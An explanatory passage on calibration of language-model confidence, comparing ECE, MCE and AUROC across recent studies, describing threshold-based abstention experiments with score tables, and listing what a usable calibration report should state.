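A model's MCE on one test is a poor guide to its MCE on a harder one. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, asked ten models to state their confidence on several tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 94% and its ECE was 0.058. On Humanity's Last Exam, which is much harder, its stated confidence still averaged 89%, but its ECE was 0.506, so its MCE was at least 0.506. A user who had checked the model only on GPQA Diamond would have had no warning of such a large error.

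The direction of the error also matters, because overconfidence leads to mistakes and underconfidence to unnecessary checks. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method, used with GPT-4o, had an ECE of 0.006 on trivia and 0.412 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The paper attributes the higher figure to confident false statements. However, it also reports the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over every possible confidence cut-off, and on TruthfulQA this was only 0.002. Confidence ranked these answers worse than chance, so the average could be this low only if nearly all of them counted as right. The calibration error was therefore very probably underconfidence.

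MCE also does not identify which answers are wrong. If a quarter of the answers at 95% confidence are false, a user who sees only the 95% cannot tell which ones. In a long response, it is also unclear which part is wrong. Abbasli and colleagues give the example of a response with three correct claims and one false one, where a single confidence of 0.7 does not show which sentence to doubt. They split responses into separate claims and calibrate a confidence for each. Claims with a calibrated confidence of 0.85 are wrong about 15% of the time, and the user can check the least certain claims first.

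### When ranking is enough

Even if a model is poorly calibrated, a user can screen its answers by rejecting those with the lowest confidence, as long as right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested this on 15 chat models with multiple-choice questions. Their simplest example is a model that always has confidence 0.9 when right and 0.8 when wrong. It is badly calibrated, but rejecting answers with confidence below 0.85 removes every mistake.

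The 2024 version of Plaut and colleagues' paper covers 14 models, each tested on questions from five test sets. A model's confidence was the probability it gave to its answer letter. Most models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not reliably better calibrated. However, the more accurate models' confidence was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. AUROC was 0.52 for Falcon 7B (29% accuracy), 0.71 for Llama 3 8B and 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo (87% accuracy). The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83.

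They then let the models abstain. A right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and an abstention scored 0. For each model, they chose the confidence threshold that gave the best score on just 20 labelled questions and applied it to the rest. These are the average scores per 100 questions:

| Model | Answering everything | Abstaining below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −29.4 | −1.5 |
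| Llama 3 8B | −24.3 | 10.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.7 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35.2 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60.0 | 65.2 |

The method does not need calibrated confidence, because the labelled questions show directly which threshold works. It helped all five models, although Mistral 7B still did slightly worse than if it had never answered. These are older models, and the test used only multiple-choice questions.

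Newer evidence also suggests that preference training distorts a model's confidence levels more than it changes how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared checkpoints from four open training recipes before and after the preference stage. On multiple-choice questions, overconfidence rose by 0.093 on average, while accuracy hardly changed. After temperature scaling, AUROC differed between the two stages by at most 0.016 in any recipe.

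Huang and colleagues report a much worse result for confidence measured by semantic entropy, the spread of meanings among repeated answers. Its AUROC was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for aligned ones, hardly better than guessing, because the aligned models so often repeated the same false name. The comparison comes from their analysis of confident errors. If it covers only those errors and similarly confident right answers, it is weaker evidence about the full range of confidence that Plaut and colleagues studied.

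Even among very confident answers, token probabilities helped somewhat to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. For aligned answers with at least 95% confidence, token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.66 for Mistral 7B and 0.72 for Qwen3 8B, while agreement between ten samples had AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.52, respectively. A user who discarded the least confident 30% of these answers would raise accuracy from 74.6% to 79.1% for Mistral and from 73.8% to 82.0% for Qwen. About one in five of the remaining answers would still be wrong, despite a confidence of at least 95%.

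Conversely, a model's confidences can be well calibrated but rank its answers poorly. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, Abbasli and colleagues lowered ECE from 0.046 to 0.013 by fitting a curve to the confidences. AUROC was still about 0.5, so filtering answers by confidence would do little better than discarding them at random.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration for deployment, because it does not show whether the model's confidence scores match its accuracy. This is right for a user who has only the scores. A user who also has a few labelled answers from the same kind of work can choose a confidence threshold based on how often the model was correct, and then it matters more how well the scores rank correct answers above wrong ones.

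Twenty labelled questions may be enough to find a useful threshold, but they cannot guarantee a low error rate. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) chooses its thresholds on one set of labelled questions, fixes them, and then uses a second set to calculate an upper limit on the error rate. If 20 accepted answers in the second set are all correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Getting the limit below 5% takes at least 59 accepted answers, all correct, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. Unlike an MCE, this limit applies directly to the answers a user would accept, but it holds only for new questions like those in the second set.

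### Leaving the decision to the model

A user could also tell the model how bad a mistake would be and let it decide whether to answer. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving models 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 100, answering makes sense only above 99% confidence. The models nearly always answered anyway, and their stated confidence and abstention rate didn't change much with the penalty. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

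The researchers then applied the correct threshold themselves to each model's stated confidence. The table shows the results on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more. Scores are average points divided by one plus the penalty, so a model that always abstained would score 0.

| Model | Model decides | Threshold applied to its stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.52 | −0.17 |
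| GPT-5 mini | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | −0.61 | −0.03 |

Stated confidence therefore contained information that the models did not use in their decisions. But all ten models in the study still scored below zero, so a user would have done better to ignore their answers. With calibrated confidence, the threshold rule could not lose points on average, because it accepts an answer only when the expected score is at least zero. The remaining loss came from overconfidence. On GPQA Diamond, where the models were less overconfident, nine of the ten scored above zero with the threshold, averaged over all penalties.

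Models seem to use some internal form of confidence when they abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues measured four models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. Low confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, adding a pattern of internal activity associated with high confidence made it abstain less, and adding the opposite pattern made it abstain more.

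This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' result if a model compares its confidence with its own threshold instead of the one the user needs. The prompts also differed. Kumaran and colleagues urged the models to abstain when no option was clearly correct, saying it was "better to be safe than sorry".

Kalai and colleagues propose that test prompts state the confidence threshold above which a model should answer. Moon tested whether small open models follow such a threshold, using 12 checkpoints with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point, so a high abstention rate may be a response to the prompt's wording rather than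 to the threshold.

Applying the threshold outside the model gave the user more control. Moon used labelled answers to the test questions to correct each model's P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true. Moon then counted an answer only if its corrected P(True) was above the threshold.

| Threshold | Questions answered, model decides | Share right | Questions answered, outside threshold | Share right |
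|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

With the outside threshold, the models answered fewer questions as the required confidence rose, and got a larger share of them right. The benefit was clear at 50%, where they answered over six times as many questions and were right well over half the time. At 75%, the difference in score was too small to distinguish from chance.

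The correction did not always carry over to new questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA with a threshold of 75%, the models answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if they had answered none. When it was fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the models declined too many questions, which did less harm. A user who fits a threshold on easy questions and applies it to hard ones should expect the more harmful error, where the model answers questions it should have declined.

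### What a usable report states

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that every benchmark result include a calibration score next to its main score, and that reviewers treat a missing one as a gap in the method, just as they would treat missing training settings. They also ask researchers to state which kind of confidence they tested, because chatbot users see only the model's words, while a company running its own model may filter answers by token probability.

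A calibration score is not enough for someone who has to set a threshold. They also need to know:

- how the researchers obtained the confidence, including the prompt and any correction;
- where the bins begin and end, with the number of answers, mean confidence and accuracy in each;
- an interval for each bin's accuracy;
- which questions the model answered, how the researchers graded them and how often it was right overall.

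The table of bins matters most, because users can use it to weigh the consequences of errors in their own application. It shows how many answers they would accept at a given threshold and how many of those were wrong, and anyone can calculate ECE or MCE from it. If the model may abstain, Moon recommends also reporting how often it does, whether that rate changes with the stated threshold, and which questions it answers.

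One row of such a report could cover the aligned Llama 3.1 8B on about 22,000 short factual questions, with the model's usual chat format and the geometric mean of token probabilities as confidence. The model gave 5,592 answers with a confidence of 95% or more, and 89.3% of these were right (95% interval 88.5% to 90.2%). The firm that needs 90% could see that accuracy at this threshold is about what it needs, with no margin, and that it should test the model on its own customers' questions before relying on it.
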